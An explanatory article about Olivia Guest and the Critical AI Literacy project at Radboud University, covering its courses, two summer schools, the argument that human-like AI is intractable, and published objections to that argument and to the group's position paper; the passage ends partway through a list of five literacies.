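# Olivia Guest and critical AI literacy teaching at Radboud University

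## Guest's post at Radboud and the Critical AI Literacy project

Olivia Guest is a computational cognitive scientist at Radboud University in Nijmegen, the Netherlands. Researchers in that field use mathematical or computer models to express theories of how the mind remembers, categorises or reasons. Much of Guest's work concerns what such models can tell scientists about minds and brains. Since 2025, Guest, Iris van Rooij and other colleagues at Radboud and elsewhere have also argued publicly that universities are bringing in AI products such as ChatGPT without debate, consent or evidence of benefit. The group calls this uncritical adoption.

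The group instead promotes critical AI literacy (CAIL), the knowledge needed to tell sound claims about AI from hype (exaggerated claims that help companies sell it) and to decide whether to reject its use. Guest and colleagues teach this at Radboud. They also argued for it in an open letter to Dutch universities in June 2025 and in a position paper with 18 authors, released as a preprint that September and published in a journal in May 2026. Guest is listed first on both. Other people run much of the rest of the project.

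### Career and research

Guest left Cyprus for Britain in 2006 to study computer science at York, then took a master's degree in cognitive and decision sciences at University College London. In 2014 she finished a PhD at Birkbeck on computer models of semantic memory, the memory for what words and things mean. After that she worked in laboratories at Oxford and again at University College London. She also spent time back in Cyprus, doing independent research at a centre with EU funding.

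Guest moved to the Netherlands in 2020 to work with Andrea E. Martin, though probably not yet in a Radboud post. Martin's research group belongs to both the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics and a Donders centre at Radboud, according to the institute's *Andrea E. Martin*, and the Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* lists Guest under the institute. Guest became an assistant professor at Radboud in 2021 and still signed the open letter *Stop the Uncritical Adoption of AI Technologies in Academia* (2025) with that title. Radboud University's staff page, *Dr O. Guest (Olivia)*, now lists Guest as an associate professor, so the promotion came after June 2025.

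In Radboud University's interview *The Educational Passion of Olivia Guest*, Guest recalls quitting academia for a time because of how hard it was on junior people, especially women, not because jobs had run out. Guest returned with a promise never to be "a cog in a bigger machine" that harmed others. The interview followed Radboud's Talent Award for 2024, which Guest attributes partly to a passion for finding out why some students feel shut out. Asked what students should take away, Guest named curiosity, contrarian views and the empathy to say "this is wrong". Critical AI literacy seems to apply much the same aims to AI.

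On the staff page Guest describes three lines of research: the theory of what computational modelling contributes to science, models of particular mental capacities such as categorisation, and criticism of trends and ideologies in AI. The criticism draws on the theory. In 2025, for example, Guest, Natalia Scharfenberg and van Rooij criticised the idea of "reverse engineering" the mind. Very few recipes yield porcelain, so a close match between a copy and the original is good evidence that the copying has succeeded. Copying a computer means reproducing its function, and a structural match is weak evidence of success because unlimited different machines can compute the same function. Cognitive scientists who believe that the mind computes should reason as they would about the computer, but the three argue that many instead point to correlations between a brain and an artificial neural network,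 as if they were checking porcelain. A modeller could fairly reply that correlations at least narrow the field of candidates, but this gives up the stronger claim that the network works the way the brain does.

### School, department and institute

Guest's affiliations are confusing because Radboud organises teaching and research separately. The School of AI, which does the teaching, has about 800 bachelor's, pre-master's and master's students, according to a job advertisement from Radboud University. It belongs to the Faculty of Social Sciences. Research happens in the Donders Institute for Brain, Cognition and Behaviour, which has six centres. One of these centres belongs to both the institute and the Faculty of Social Sciences, according to Radboud University's *Donders Centre for Cognition*.

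The AI staff of that centre work in three departments, which Radboud University's *DCC - AI* lists as Cognitive Science & Artificial Intelligence, Human Centered Intelligent Systems, and Machine Learning & Neural Computing. Guest signed the open letter as a member of the first. Van Rooij heads that department, according to the website of *Summer School Critical AI Literacy*, a course they were both connected with.

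Van Rooij is professor of computational cognitive science and leads the Computational Cognitive Science research group, according to Radboud University's *Prof. I.J.E.I. van Rooij (Iris)*. The group's methods include computational complexity analysis, the study of how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. Radboud University's *Computational Cognitive Science* also lists critical reflection on the use of AI in science and society among the group's contributions, so the criticism falls within van Rooij's official area of research.

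The Critical AI Literacy project is based at a university that builds AI. Radboud University's *Artificial Intelligence*, which covers all three research areas together, lists creating algorithms for "machines that think and behave more naturally" as one of its aims. So Guest and van Rooij work beside colleagues, and teach students, who may well hope to make machines more like people.

### What the group means by the term

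The group defines critical AI literacy (CAIL) with those students and colleagues in mind. On *Critical AI*, a resource page at olivia.science, Guest quotes from a 2025 post that Guest, van Rooij, Barbara Müller and Marcela Suarez wrote for the website Civics of Technology. They use CAIL to mean all the knowledge a person needs before taking an "expert-level critical perspective" on AI. Someone with that knowledge can, for instance, separate hype from real claims in theoretical computer science.

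Their worked example is the belief that human-like systems are a sensible or possible goal, which they attribute to circular reasoning and to anthropomorphism, the habit of reading human traits into machines. They argue that to see this, a person has to learn the principles of AI where computer science and cognitive science meet, without unchecked interference from the technology industry. They grant that people can reject the belief in other ways, but they think their own AI students and colleagues are often already caught up in an uncritical computationalism, the doctrine that thinking is a kind of computing.

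This is an unusual way to define a literacy, because the example includes one of the group's own conclusions. A computer scientist who knows the theory thoroughly and still thinks human-like AI is possible would seemingly not yet count as literate. The group can reply that the conclusion follows from the theory, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues published a formal argument against that possibility in 2024, but this part of the definition then depends on whether that argument is sound.

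On the same page, Guest adds two practical goals. One is to "repatriate" the university's technological infrastructure, which means taking it back from outside suppliers. The other is to protect students and staff from deskilling, which means losing a skill or never acquiring it because a machine does the task. Neither goal requires a view on whether human-like AI is possible. A university that considers AI very capable could still worry about its dependence on Microsoft or about students who never learn to write.

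Members of the group do not always define critical AI literacy in the same way. The organisers of the 2025 summer school described it as the ability to understand the "societal, ecological, and economic costs and limitations of AI" and to make decisions accordingly. A policymaker could acquire this ability without learning any complexity theory. Guest, Suarez and van Rooij also divide critical AI literacy into five literacies, which Downes (2025) lists as conceptual clarity, critical thinking, decoloniality, respecting expertise and slow science.

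Ordinary "AI literacy" is mostly about using the tools competently. The University of Melbourne's *Who does AI literacy empower?*, a project that received seed funding in 2026, describes current university frameworks as mainly concerned with using AI effectively and within university policy. Data & Society's *Building Civic Strength for an AI Era* (2026) describes employers and educators embracing AI literacy as preparation for work, with little agreement on what the term means. Both organisations want to replace the approach they describe, so neither is neutral, but their accounts agree.

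Other Dutch groups also use the term "critical AI literacy", but for teaching that differs from that of Guest and colleagues. The University of Groningen Library's *Critical AI Literacy Module*, a two-hour self-study course, covers the limits and ethics of generative AI as well as how to apply it responsibly. In *CARE*, a project running from 2022 to 2027 at HU University of Applied Sciences Utrecht, staff develop training in critical AI literacy so that students, teachers and professionals can "use AI responsibly and reflectively". Radboud's own language centre also uses the phrase in a rival sense, which led to a dispute with the group in 2026. Guest and colleagues differ mainly in treating refusal as a normal outcome of being well informed, while the others cover many of the same harms and then teach people to use the tools with care.

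### Where the phrase came from

The phrase "critical AI literacy" was in use in the United States before the Radboud project adopted it. Critical AI @ Rutgers is an interdisciplinary initiative at Rutgers University in New Jersey that began as a working group of the Rutgers Center for Cultural Analysis. On 6 October 2023 it held a public symposium titled "Critical AI Literacy in a Time of Chatbots". According to the programme, speakers from computer science, writing studies and English discussed what critical AI literacy is and why people need it.

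The Rutgers organisers criticised some of the same things as the Radboud group. In their guide for teachers, *Teaching Critical AI Literacies*, they object to describing chatbots as "god-like" or as the cause of an imminent catastrophe, and complain that prominent people dwell on existential risks and neglect harms already happening. They call their initiative one of "many groups, national and international" that promote critical AI literacy as the best answer.

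By June 2025 the Radboud group was using the phrase as well. Suarez, Müller, Guest and van Rooij published a short piece on sustainability, *Critical AI Literacy* (2025), on 12 June, and the summer school of that name opened eleven days later. The dates make it possible that the group borrowed the phrase from Rutgers, but they do not prove it. So many groups were using similar words that the Radboud researchers could have picked it up almost anywhere.

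Van Rooij criticised chatbots in universities before either event. The open letter's reading list includes van Rooij's December 2022 blog post "Against automated plagiarism", published within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The post is a plausible starting point for the Radboud argument, but it is weak evidence about the phrase, which does not appear in its title.

### The CAIL project

Radboud presents the CAIL project in two different ways. Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, the version about resisting or reclaiming AI, aims to offer "expert critical perspectives on AI in science and society". It opens by charging that people are using AI to hollow out public institutions, worsen inequality and climate change, spread misinformation, devalue artists' work and deskill lawyers, scientists, teachers and doctors. For these charges it cites three papers from 2025, all by members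 of the group, so a reader who wants independent evidence has to follow the citations inside those papers.

According to the same text, the project is committed to scientific integrity, sustainability, diversity, digital sovereignty and democracy. It is meant to help students, academics and professionals find ways of "resisting or reclaiming AI" in their own work, partly through courses at the School of AI.

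Guest links to a second Radboud University page with the same title, *Critical AI Literacy (CAIL)*, as the project's homepage. This page describes developing teaching materials for a much wider public: primary and secondary school children, students in higher education, teachers, school leaders and members of school boards. The harms it lists are also more concrete. They include energy use, workers earning less than the minimum wage, breaches of copyright and the Dutch welfare fraud scandal, in which the authorities wrongly treated large numbers of families as fraudsters. The project staff write that no educational infrastructure for teaching critical AI literacy yet exists. This is hard to reconcile with courses like Groningen's, unless the Radboud group uses the phrase in its own sense.

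The definition that Guest quotes does not quite fit these audiences. A ten-year-old will not reach an "expert-level critical perspective" on computability, and a school board member probably won't either. A third page, Radboud University's *Fostering Critical AI Literacy (CAIL) in education and communication*, seems to deal with the problem by using another definition. The project staff borrow it from Veldhuis and colleagues (2025), for whom critical literacy means encouraging learners to "analyze, question, critique, and transform the information they encounter".

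The tone changes with the definition. The staff ask how teachers and students can learn to make choices, guided by their values, about "when (not) to use AI technologies", and they promise to develop and validate the materials. Like school managers, they worry about extra workload, privacy, rising subscription fees and dependence on commercial suppliers. The brackets around "not" allow for a school that considers the question and decides to buy. In practice this is close to what Groningen and Utrecht teach.

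The project most likely has two strands under one name, one for universities and the professions and the other for schools, though none of the three descriptions mentions a split. The two descriptions aimed at schools share a subtitle, a list of audiences and some nearly identical sentences, which suggests that one is a reworking of the other. The version about resisting AI has a different purpose and relies on the School of AI. The schools strand may be based in communication science, Müller's field, since Radboud University's *The CAIL research project in the media* lists Communication and Media as the responsible unit.

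### Who does what

The university says "an interdisciplinary team" from fields including computer science, political science and the humanities leads the project, but does not name its members. Van Rooij appears to lead it, since she organised both the project's 2025 symposium, with Müller and Leonard Block Santos, and the 2025 summer school, with Suarez, Müller and Johan Kwisthout, a Radboud professor who works on probabilistic models. Guest organised neither, although the summer school's reading list included a paper by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues. Müller works outside the AI departments, as an associate professor of communication at Radboud's Behavioural Science Institute. Suarez lectures at the School of AI on critical intersectional perspectives on AI, and was the contact for the summer school.

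Guest contributes mainly through writing and public argument. Radboud University's press release, *Opposing the inevitability of AI at universities is possible and necessary*, identifies Guest as lead author of the position paper, *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*. Suarez and Müller are listed next and van Rooij last, a position that in many sciences goes to the senior researcher. Guest also wrote the definition with three co-authors, and the university files the project's press coverage under the names of Guest, van Rooij and Müller. The resource page is Guest's own work, and Guest presents it as critical AI literacy "from my perspective".

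## The courses: AI as a Science and the two summer schools

Guest taught Radboud's AI students to question their own field in a course called AI as a Science, which ran from 2020/21 to 2024/25. It started about two years before ChatGPT appeared and several years before the group began writing about critical AI literacy. In June 2025 some of Guest's colleagues held a summer school for outsiders, and Guest helped to lead another in 2026. All three courses began with what AI is, but the teachers' aim changed from exploring an open question about AI to working out how to resist it.

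### AI as a Science

AI as a Science was a third-year bachelor's course, probably an elective, since third-year students choose everything except their thesis. According to a catalogue entry for the course manual, *AI as a science*, Guest wanted students to answer three questions for themselves: "Is AI a science? Can it be? Will it be?"

It is not obvious whether AI is a science. People who build a winning chess program have not necessarily explained anything about how people play chess, or about intelligence. Guest's students discussed what scientists contribute to the development of AI, what AI researchers contribute to the study of computation and intelligence, and whether either role brings ethical duties. They also had to define "science" and "AI" in their own words.

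The historical part went back to ancient China and Greece, and one learning goal was to work out when AI-like ideas first emerged. Students also considered whether AI was heading for another "winter", a period when funding and interest dry up because of disappointment with AI. This history gives students some reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it is not a reliable guide to what will happen next. AI boomed during the five years the course ran, so anyone who had predicted a winter from the earlier pattern would have been wrong.

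Teaching combined lectures with discussion. Teams prepared a presentation of at most ten minutes, and students wrote a final essay on a related topic of their choice, as either a literature review or a journal article. In Radboud University's interview about teaching, Guest describes letting students explore any topic "within reason", helping them find sources outside the "white masculine mainstream" and allowing them to question what counts as an academic reference.

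The manual, Radboud University's *AI as a Science* (2025), came out on 9 July 2025, after the course had ended. A draft of Radboud University's *Education and Examination Regulations 2025-2026*, dated 12 June 2025, lists the course among those the university no longer teaches and allows students who had not passed to resubmit an essay. So the manual probably served to preserve the course for teachers elsewhere. It contains the readings, the learning goals and instructions for the essay and presentation. Other teachers may adapt it for non-commercial use if they credit the source and share their version on the same terms.

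Radboud seems not to have replaced AI as a Science. The draft regulations include a note when a new course replaces an old one, as with Formal Reasoning for AI, but there is no such note for AI as a Science. The closest new course is Critical Intersectional Theories for AI, a third-year elective worth 3 credits, or 84 hours of work. Intersectional theories deal with how racism, sexism and other kinds of discrimination combine. Judging by its title, the elective is about whom AI harms, whereas Guest's course was about what kind of knowledge AI research produces.

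Suarez is the university's lecturer in critical intersectional perspectives on AI, so she probably teaches the new elective. However, Radboud University's *Dr M. Suarez Estrada (Marcela)* mentions only courses on sustainable AI and bias in AI. The elective has room for 50 students.

Radboud has given no public reason for ending Guest's course, and after five years Guest may simply have wanted to teach something else. The same revision of the degree moved Sustainable AI from the third-year electives to the second year, where every course is compulsory. Second-year students also take Societal Impact of AI (6 credits) and Philosophy of Science (3 credits). Every AI student must now study at least some of the group's themes, which was probably not true while Guest's course was running. This makes it less likely that the course ended because Radboud wanted less criticism of AI, although in the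 2025 post quoted on olivia.science, Guest and three co-authors complain that they have the expertise to correct their AI students' uncritical beliefs, "but not always the institutional support".

### The 2025 summer school

The first summer school, "Critical AI Literacy: Navigating Sustainability Challenges", took place from 23 to 27 June 2025. Kwisthout was the course leader, according to the course's listing, *Critical AI Literacy*, in the directory Summer Schools in Europe. The course cost 888 euros and was worth 2 credits, or 56 hours of work, which is about twice the hours on the timetable.

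The organisers had "(future) policymakers and AI users" in mind. Their example was an organisation that adopts generative AI for customer service or advertising. The systems use energy and water, may infringe copyright, and can produce output that reinforces stereotypes, all of which may conflict with the organisation's sustainability goals. Participants were to learn how to decide in such a case.

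According to the timetable on *Summer School Critical AI Literacy*, Monday was for introductions, main concepts and project instructions. Tuesday morning began with a session on the basics of AI, followed by an hour called "Resisting AI hype: Cognitive Science and AI". Participants could prepare for that hour by reading or by watching videos. The two papers were one by the linguist Emily Bender on dehumanisation and the 2024 paper in which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue that human-like AI is not a realistic goal.

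The rest of the teaching was mainly about sustainability. On Tuesday afternoon the class distinguished whether AI can help make other things sustainable from whether AI itself is sustainable, two questions that people often confuse. A Wednesday morning session covered social and environmental harms along AI's global supply chain.

The next session asked whether AI systems can help people make sustainable decisions in a trustworthy and transparent way. The reading was a surprising choice, because in it Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that behavioural scientists have led public policy astray by trying to improve individual choices when the trouble lies in the wider system. If they are right, an AI adviser that nudges people towards greener choices addresses the wrong problem. The same objection applies to the summer school, because teaching 20 or 30 people to make better decisions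 about AI also focuses on individuals. If policymakers attended, the organisers could fairly reply that these are the people who change systems.

The participants had two "vlog demo" sessions on Wednesday afternoon. On Thursday morning they reflected on vlogs in a session about AI use and their personal and professional values, so the vlogs were probably video diaries about their own relationship with AI. They then looked at where AI conflicts with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. After lunch they drew how their values, profession and use of AI agreed or clashed.

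The timetable left three 90-minute sessions for project work before Friday's presentations. Four and a half hours is enough to plan a change in one's own workplace, but hardly enough to investigate whether it would work.

The school's wider reading list, *Resources*, has 14 articles, of which Guest co-wrote four. The others cover topics such as AI models' water use, data workers in four countries and a Dutch court case about algorithms in the welfare state. There are also news stories about data centres in Mexico and Memphis. Judging by the titles, nearly everything on the list is about harms and costs. Weighing benefits was one of the school's objectives, but participants would have had to look elsewhere to learn what an organisation might gain from AI.

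### The 2026 summer school

Suarez, Guest and van Rooij led the second school, "Critical AI Literacies for Resisting and Reclaiming", from 22 to 26 June 2026, according to Summer Schools in Europe. They designed it for people in the public sector, including education, healthcare, law, journalism and government. In *Summer School*, van Rooij (2026) promised a "gentle" week of self-study, interactive lectures and discussion, starting with "what even is AI?" and ending with a self-directed group project.

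The school was again worth 2 credits, and participants received a digital certificate. Radboud University's *Critical AI Literacies for Resisting and Reclaiming* lists a limit of 30 participants and a fee of 925 euros, or 787 for early applicants, excluding travel and accommodation. The organisers particularly encouraged people from underrepresented groups to apply. The fee could deter some of them, although discounts and scholarships were available to those who qualified.

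Applicants needed no prior knowledge, but they did have to send a CV and a motivation letter, and to be willing to take part in a project on resisting AI hype. The two schools each had six learning objectives, which show how far the aim had changed:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Understand AI's capabilities, limitations and applications | Get a clearer concept of AI, its forms and its meanings |
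| 2 | Evaluate its effects on inequality, work and the environment | Understand how the science of human cognition can help resist AI hype |
| 3 | Identify ethical and practical problems, such as copyright and stereotypes | Uncover pseudoscientific claims about AI |
| 4 | Fit AI use into an organisation's sustainability strategy | Use intersectional theories to analyse social harms, such as exploited labour |
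| 5 | Analyse the costs, benefits and trade-offs of adopting AI | Grasp how AI relates to sustainability and "environmental devastation" |
| 6 | Guide the responsible integration of AI into policy and organisations | Carry out a project that starts to resist AI in a specific context |

In 2025 a participant could meet every objective and still finish the week with a plan for adopting AI. In 2026 that would have been difficult, because the last of the six objectives is to start resisting AI and none mentions benefits. The title includes "Reclaiming", which might have left room for some use of AI, but the objectives do not mention it.

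The organisers, however, described the project as resisting AI in the objectives and as resisting AI hype in the entry requirements. A hospital that rejected a supplier's inflated claims about a scan-reading program, tested the program properly and then bought it would be resisting hype but not AI. If the organisers accepted projects like that, the 2026 school was closer to the first school than its title suggests.

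The published sources also changed. In 2025 the timetable listed five papers for particular sessions, only one of them by members of the group. For 2026 Radboud listed five sources, all by the group: the position paper, two shorter pieces, Guest's resource page and the CAIL project page. These were sources for a course description, so the reading during the week may have been broader, but an applicant who prepared from them would have seen only one side of the subject.

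One of the five helps to explain why benefits disappeared from the objectives. *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies* (Guest, Suarez and van Rooij, 2025) insists that AI must not be allowed to drive change in education or research, "even positive change", because shared values should. Someone who accepts this has less reason to teach people how to weigh AI's benefits against its drawbacks, at least in universities. The organisers could also point out that public-sector staff hear plenty about the benefits from suppliers and managers, so a single week can reasonably concentrate on the drawbacks. That defence works better for staff who want arguments against a decision already made than for staff who still have to decide.

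The group probably did not change its mind between the two summers, despite the change of aim. The early-booking discount for the first school ended on 1 April 2025, so the organisers had most likely written its description by March. In *Critical AI Literacy*, which came out shortly before the school opened, the group asked how universities can avoid being "coopted and corrupted" by the AI industry. The group dated its open letter 27 June, the day the school closed. So three of the first school's four organisers, Suarez, Müller and van Rooij, were already arguing for resistance when they held a course on informed decisions.

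A change of leadership is a more likely explanation. Kwisthout and Müller helped organise the 2025 school but did not lead the 2026 one, for which Guest joined van Rooij and Suarez. The new description also matches Radboud University's stated purpose for the CAIL project. The 2025 school had at least one session on resisting hype, so the teaching may have changed less than the advertising. The organisers do not seem to have published a timetable for 2026, which would help settle this.

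### What the students learned

The 2026 school very likely went ahead, because Radboud University added "course confirmed" to its title after applications had opened. No account of the week seems to be public, and the participants' projects from 2025 and 2026 don't seem to be public either. The projects would be the most useful evidence of what people did with the teaching, since both schools ended with participants applying it to a real setting.

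The three courses have no public enrolment figures, evaluation results or detailed student accounts, so their effects are undocumented. The university probably has some evidence, because the 2025 timetable set aside 15 minutes for an online evaluation. The degree regulations also require the dean to ensure that courses are systematically evaluated, and this should have covered AI as a Science.

The closest thing to evidence from students is about Guest as a teacher. In the interview about teaching, Guest mentions testimonials that students gave for the 2024 Talent Award, and recalls hearing from students that Guest's efforts had improved the culture of the School of AI. This suggests that students trusted Guest, which may well help when a teacher asks them to doubt their own field. But students wrote the testimonials to support a prize, and seem to have written about how the school treated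 them. The testimonials do not show whether anyone who took AI as a Science became better at judging claims about AI.

The organisers could test that ability fairly easily by asking participants to judge a mixture of exaggerated and well-supported claims about AI on the Monday, and a similar mixture on the Friday. The test would need both kinds of claim, because a participant who had only learned to reject everything would get only the well-supported ones wrong.

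## The papers behind the teaching and the objections to them

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) set out to prove that nobody can build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from human data in a realistic amount of time. By AGI they mean AI with human-level or human-like cognition. The paper was preparatory reading for the 2025 summer school's session on resisting hype. Judging by its content, it also fits two objectives of the 2026 school: getting a clearer concept of AI, and using the science of human cognition to resist hype. The organisers do not seem to have matched papers to objectives.

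To clarify the concept, the authors list different meanings of "AI": the idea that thinking is a kind of computing, the hope of recreating intelligence, a particular system, a field of research, or a label that helps sell products. They accept for the sake of argument that thinking is computing, but deny that engineers can therefore reproduce it. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that flying pigs are possible in principle too.

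### The intractability argument

"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build AGI by machine learning, which means fitting a program to examples. Ingenia works under much better conditions than any real engineer. The data contain no errors or bias, a suitable program exists, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

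Each example pairs a situation $s$ with something a person did in it. A string of $n$ bits describes the situation, so $n$ measures how complex situations can get. Out of a fixed set of possible behaviours $B$, people might show only those in a smaller set $B_s$. Ingenia samples examples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and has to find a program $A$, no longer than some limit $K$, for which

$$P(A \text{ acts human-like}) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n).$$

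The first term is the probability that, in a situation drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the program picks a behaviour from $B_s$, the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. The fraction is the probability of doing so by picking at random. If a person would show only one of four possible behaviours, random picking succeeds 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do only slightly better. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of $n$. Ingenia needs to succeed only with a probability that meets a similar condition. The authors call this problem AI-by-Learning.

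They then argue by contradiction, using a different problem called Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Someone supplies random samples of bit strings, each with a label of 0 or 1, and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The problem is to find out which.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable: no method can solve it in a realistic amount of time once the inputs grow large.
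3. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. Anyone could feed it the samples, treating the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours.
4. They could run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
5. If the best program beat chance, a perfect predictor would exist, and otherwise it would not. Ingenia's method would thus give a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance, which has none, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

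"Intractable" here means NP-hard, so the result depends on the conjecture that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

The authors conclude from this that any AI that engineers build in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which looks human-like in casual use but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because people can apply these to an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, since a fast way of making and joining the pieces would be a fast way of making the whole.

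### The gap in the proof

Guerzhoy (2024) pointed out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ changes its meaning partway through the argument. It is introduced as the pattern of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any pattern that a computer can sample quickly. So the theorem shows that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program could produce, which computer scientists have roughly known since the 1980s. It does not show that human behaviour is one of the patterns that are too hard to learn.

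Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, tests the proof by replacing "AGI" with "classifying the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled images. Every step still follows, even though a neural network learned to classify those images well in 2012. By the same reasoning, no machine could learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Learning worked on ImageNet because the network's design suited the regularities in natural images, an advantage that researchers call an inductive bias. Human behaviour also has regularities that a learning method could exploit. Chess players' moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. To repair the proof, the authors would have to define "human-like" mathematically and then show that such behaviour is hard to learn, whatever inductive bias the method has.

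Guerzhoy seems to be right. Van Rooij and colleagues themselves write that Perfect-vs-Chance has "no special connection to human cognition", but their proof uses its data as the input to Ingenia's method. A method that worked on human behaviour could fail on that data, and then there would be no contradiction.

One possible defence is that $\mathcal{D}$ is not completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample it quickly. Guerzhoy attributes this point to the paper and to van Rooij, and replies that the restriction still allows plenty of behaviour that no human would produce. A better defence is that people with pen and paper can in principle compute anything a computer can, so human behaviour might include arbitrarily difficult patterns. But these patterns may be easier to learn if the data include what people write down along the way, and without those notes the task may be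 hard for an uninteresting reason. For example, neither a machine nor a human onlooker could learn to predict messages that someone encrypts with a secret random key.

Guerzhoy has not proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, so it may still turn out to be intractable. Guerzhoy also agrees that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable. That is worth teaching to people who hear otherwise from AI companies, but it is much weaker than the claim that every AI system of the next few decades will be a decoy.

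### AI in psychology

In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), van Rooij and Guest still treat the 2024 result as established. They warn psychologists against mistaking AI systems for minds or theories, and against trying to automate cognitive science. The paper came out on 16 June 2026, six days before the summer school opened, and fits the school's objective of uncovering pseudoscientific claims about AI.

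Psychologists fall into the trap about minds when they run experiments on chatbots instead of people. In Radboud University's *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, Van Rooij objects that training can "never" bring AI to human-level cognition. This goes further than the 2024 paper, whose prediction covered the next few decades, and the gap in the proof affects it too. A simpler reason to keep human participants is that psychologists cannot know whether a chatbot answers as people would without asking some people.

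The argument about theories is much stronger. Guest compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides by the moon's gravity. A model that predicts what people will say or do may likewise not help psychologists understand how those people think. The argument holds however accurate the predictions become, so it does not depend on any limit to AI. But it applies only to treating a model's predictions as a theory. If an AI system wrote down an explicit theory of memory, psychologists would have to judge it as they would a colleague's.

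Van Rooij and Guest think that automating cognitive science would fail because finding good theories is intractable. Radboud University also quotes Guest on the risks of trying, including getting stuck in existing theories and deskilling future scientists. Van Rooij partly blames universities, which ask researchers for as many papers as possible although "good science is slow".

### Tobacco, petroleum and the case for refusal

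The position paper is more about universities than minds, and it best fits the 2026 school's final objective, a project that starts to resist AI. Guest and colleagues argue that universities are repeating the mistake of accepting an industry's reasoning, as they did with tobacco and petroleum. In Radboud University's press release, Guest recalls that tobacco companies cited university research they had funded as evidence that their products were healthy. Van Rooij adds that the AI industry now funds a lot of AI research, which could distort the results in a similar way.

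The comparison works well as an argument about funding, because a sponsor can bias research on a useful product as easily as on a deadly one. It works less well as an argument for refusal. Cigarettes have no academic use, so a university loses nothing by banning them. Petroleum is a more awkward example, because it was enormously useful as well as enormously harmful. A society that had seen the harm early would probably have used less petroleum, and used it more carefully, rather than none.

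The authors also reject several claims that they attribute to the AI industry:

- Universities must embrace the future. Guest calls the "inevitability" of AI a marketing frame.
- The present wave of excitement is unlike earlier ones. The position paper quotes AI hype going back decades, which particularly struck the writer of the blog post *70 years of AI hype* (2025). As early as 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon announced that there were machines "that think, that learn and create". Simon was far too early, but a premature forecast can still come true later.
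- AI systems are like people. The authors blame this belief on anthropomorphism and circular reasoning. They also object to phrases like "generative AI", which they think people use to dazzle and to avoid scrutiny.
- Students are all cheating, or all need AI. Guest says that "study after study" shows students want to think critically, and that large numbers would favour a ban on ChatGPT and similar tools, but the press release does not name the studies.

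*"Uncritical AI Adoption" vs. the Gain Equation*, a blog post replying to the position paper, describes an academic writing workshop that its writer had just taught. The class spent over an hour and a half on five principles for good sentences and saw examples of AI breaking them. Three of the four teams still chose to leave all language revision to AI. Four teams are weak evidence, but their choice supports Guest's fear of deskilling better than it supports the picture of students who would rather do without AI.

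The same writer thinks the smoking comparison fails because teachers can keep cigarettes out of a classroom but cannot keep out AI, which is already built into Word and Google. This is a fair practical point, but in making it the writer also concedes one of the group's main complaints, that AI reaches classrooms "without proper debate or consent", in van Rooij's words.

### Does the position paper condemn all AI use?

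A reply on the blog Replication Index, *Against the "Against"*, argues that the paper treats all AI use as uncritical. Its writer, who worked on it with ChatGPT, describes four uses that could raise academic standards: learning statistics interactively, questioning competing theories, understanding difficult texts, and polishing the English of non-native speakers.

The accusation is partly right. The authors judge AI by five principles of research integrity (honesty, scrupulousness, transparency, independence and responsibility), which leave some room for critical use. A researcher could satisfy most of them by using an open-source program tested for the task and disclosing its use. But the preprint ends by comparing a refusal to use AI with giving up smoking, which suggests abstaining from AI rather than using it critically. Readers who conclude that the authors oppose all use of chatbots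 are therefore close to right.

Help with English is the hardest of the four uses for the group to dismiss. It is unfair for reviewers to mark down a good experiment for clumsy prose, since the researcher's main skill is in the experiment. The group could reply that people work out what they think by writing, but this is a better argument against having AI draft a paper than against having it correct the grammar. The writer also claims that AI helps people learn statistics without deskilling them, but offers only personal experience as evidence.

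Downes (2025), a Canadian specialist in online learning, doubts that uncritical adoption exists, because academics have criticised AI more than any other technology Downes has seen in the field. This objection misses what the group means by the term, since a university can buy a product without asking its lecturers, even when they criticise it loudly.

Downes's other objection is that the authors attack AI when they should be defending the university's values. The position paper does name some of these values, including sustainability, openness and diversity, as limits on the use of AI. Downes thinks these values need explicit defence, and that attacking AI instead helps their opponents. This is good strategic advice, because a university with clear rules on privacy and open software could apply them to whatever a supplier offers next, whether or not it contained AI.

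### The five literacies

Three months after the preprint, in *Towards Critical Artificial Intelligence Literacies*, Guest and colleagues gave shared values a more central place. In plain terms, and with examples mostly from the group's other work, the five literacies in that paper, which overlap, are:

- Conceptual clarity means using words that refer to something definite. Someone who hears that a hospital "uses AI" would ask whether this means a chatbot or a program that reads scans.
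- Critical thinking means checking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence. Van Rooij and colleagues complain, for instance, that AI researchers treat "better than the previous system" as if it meant "accurate".
- Decoloniality means questioning the habit of treating the views and interests of powerful, formerly colonial countries as the standard for everyone. The first summer school's *Resources* include an article by Abeba Birhane on the "algorithmic colonization" of Africa.
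- Respecting expertise means giving proper weight to people who know a subject. A school would ask experienced teachers, and not only the supplier, whether a chatbot helps children learn to read.
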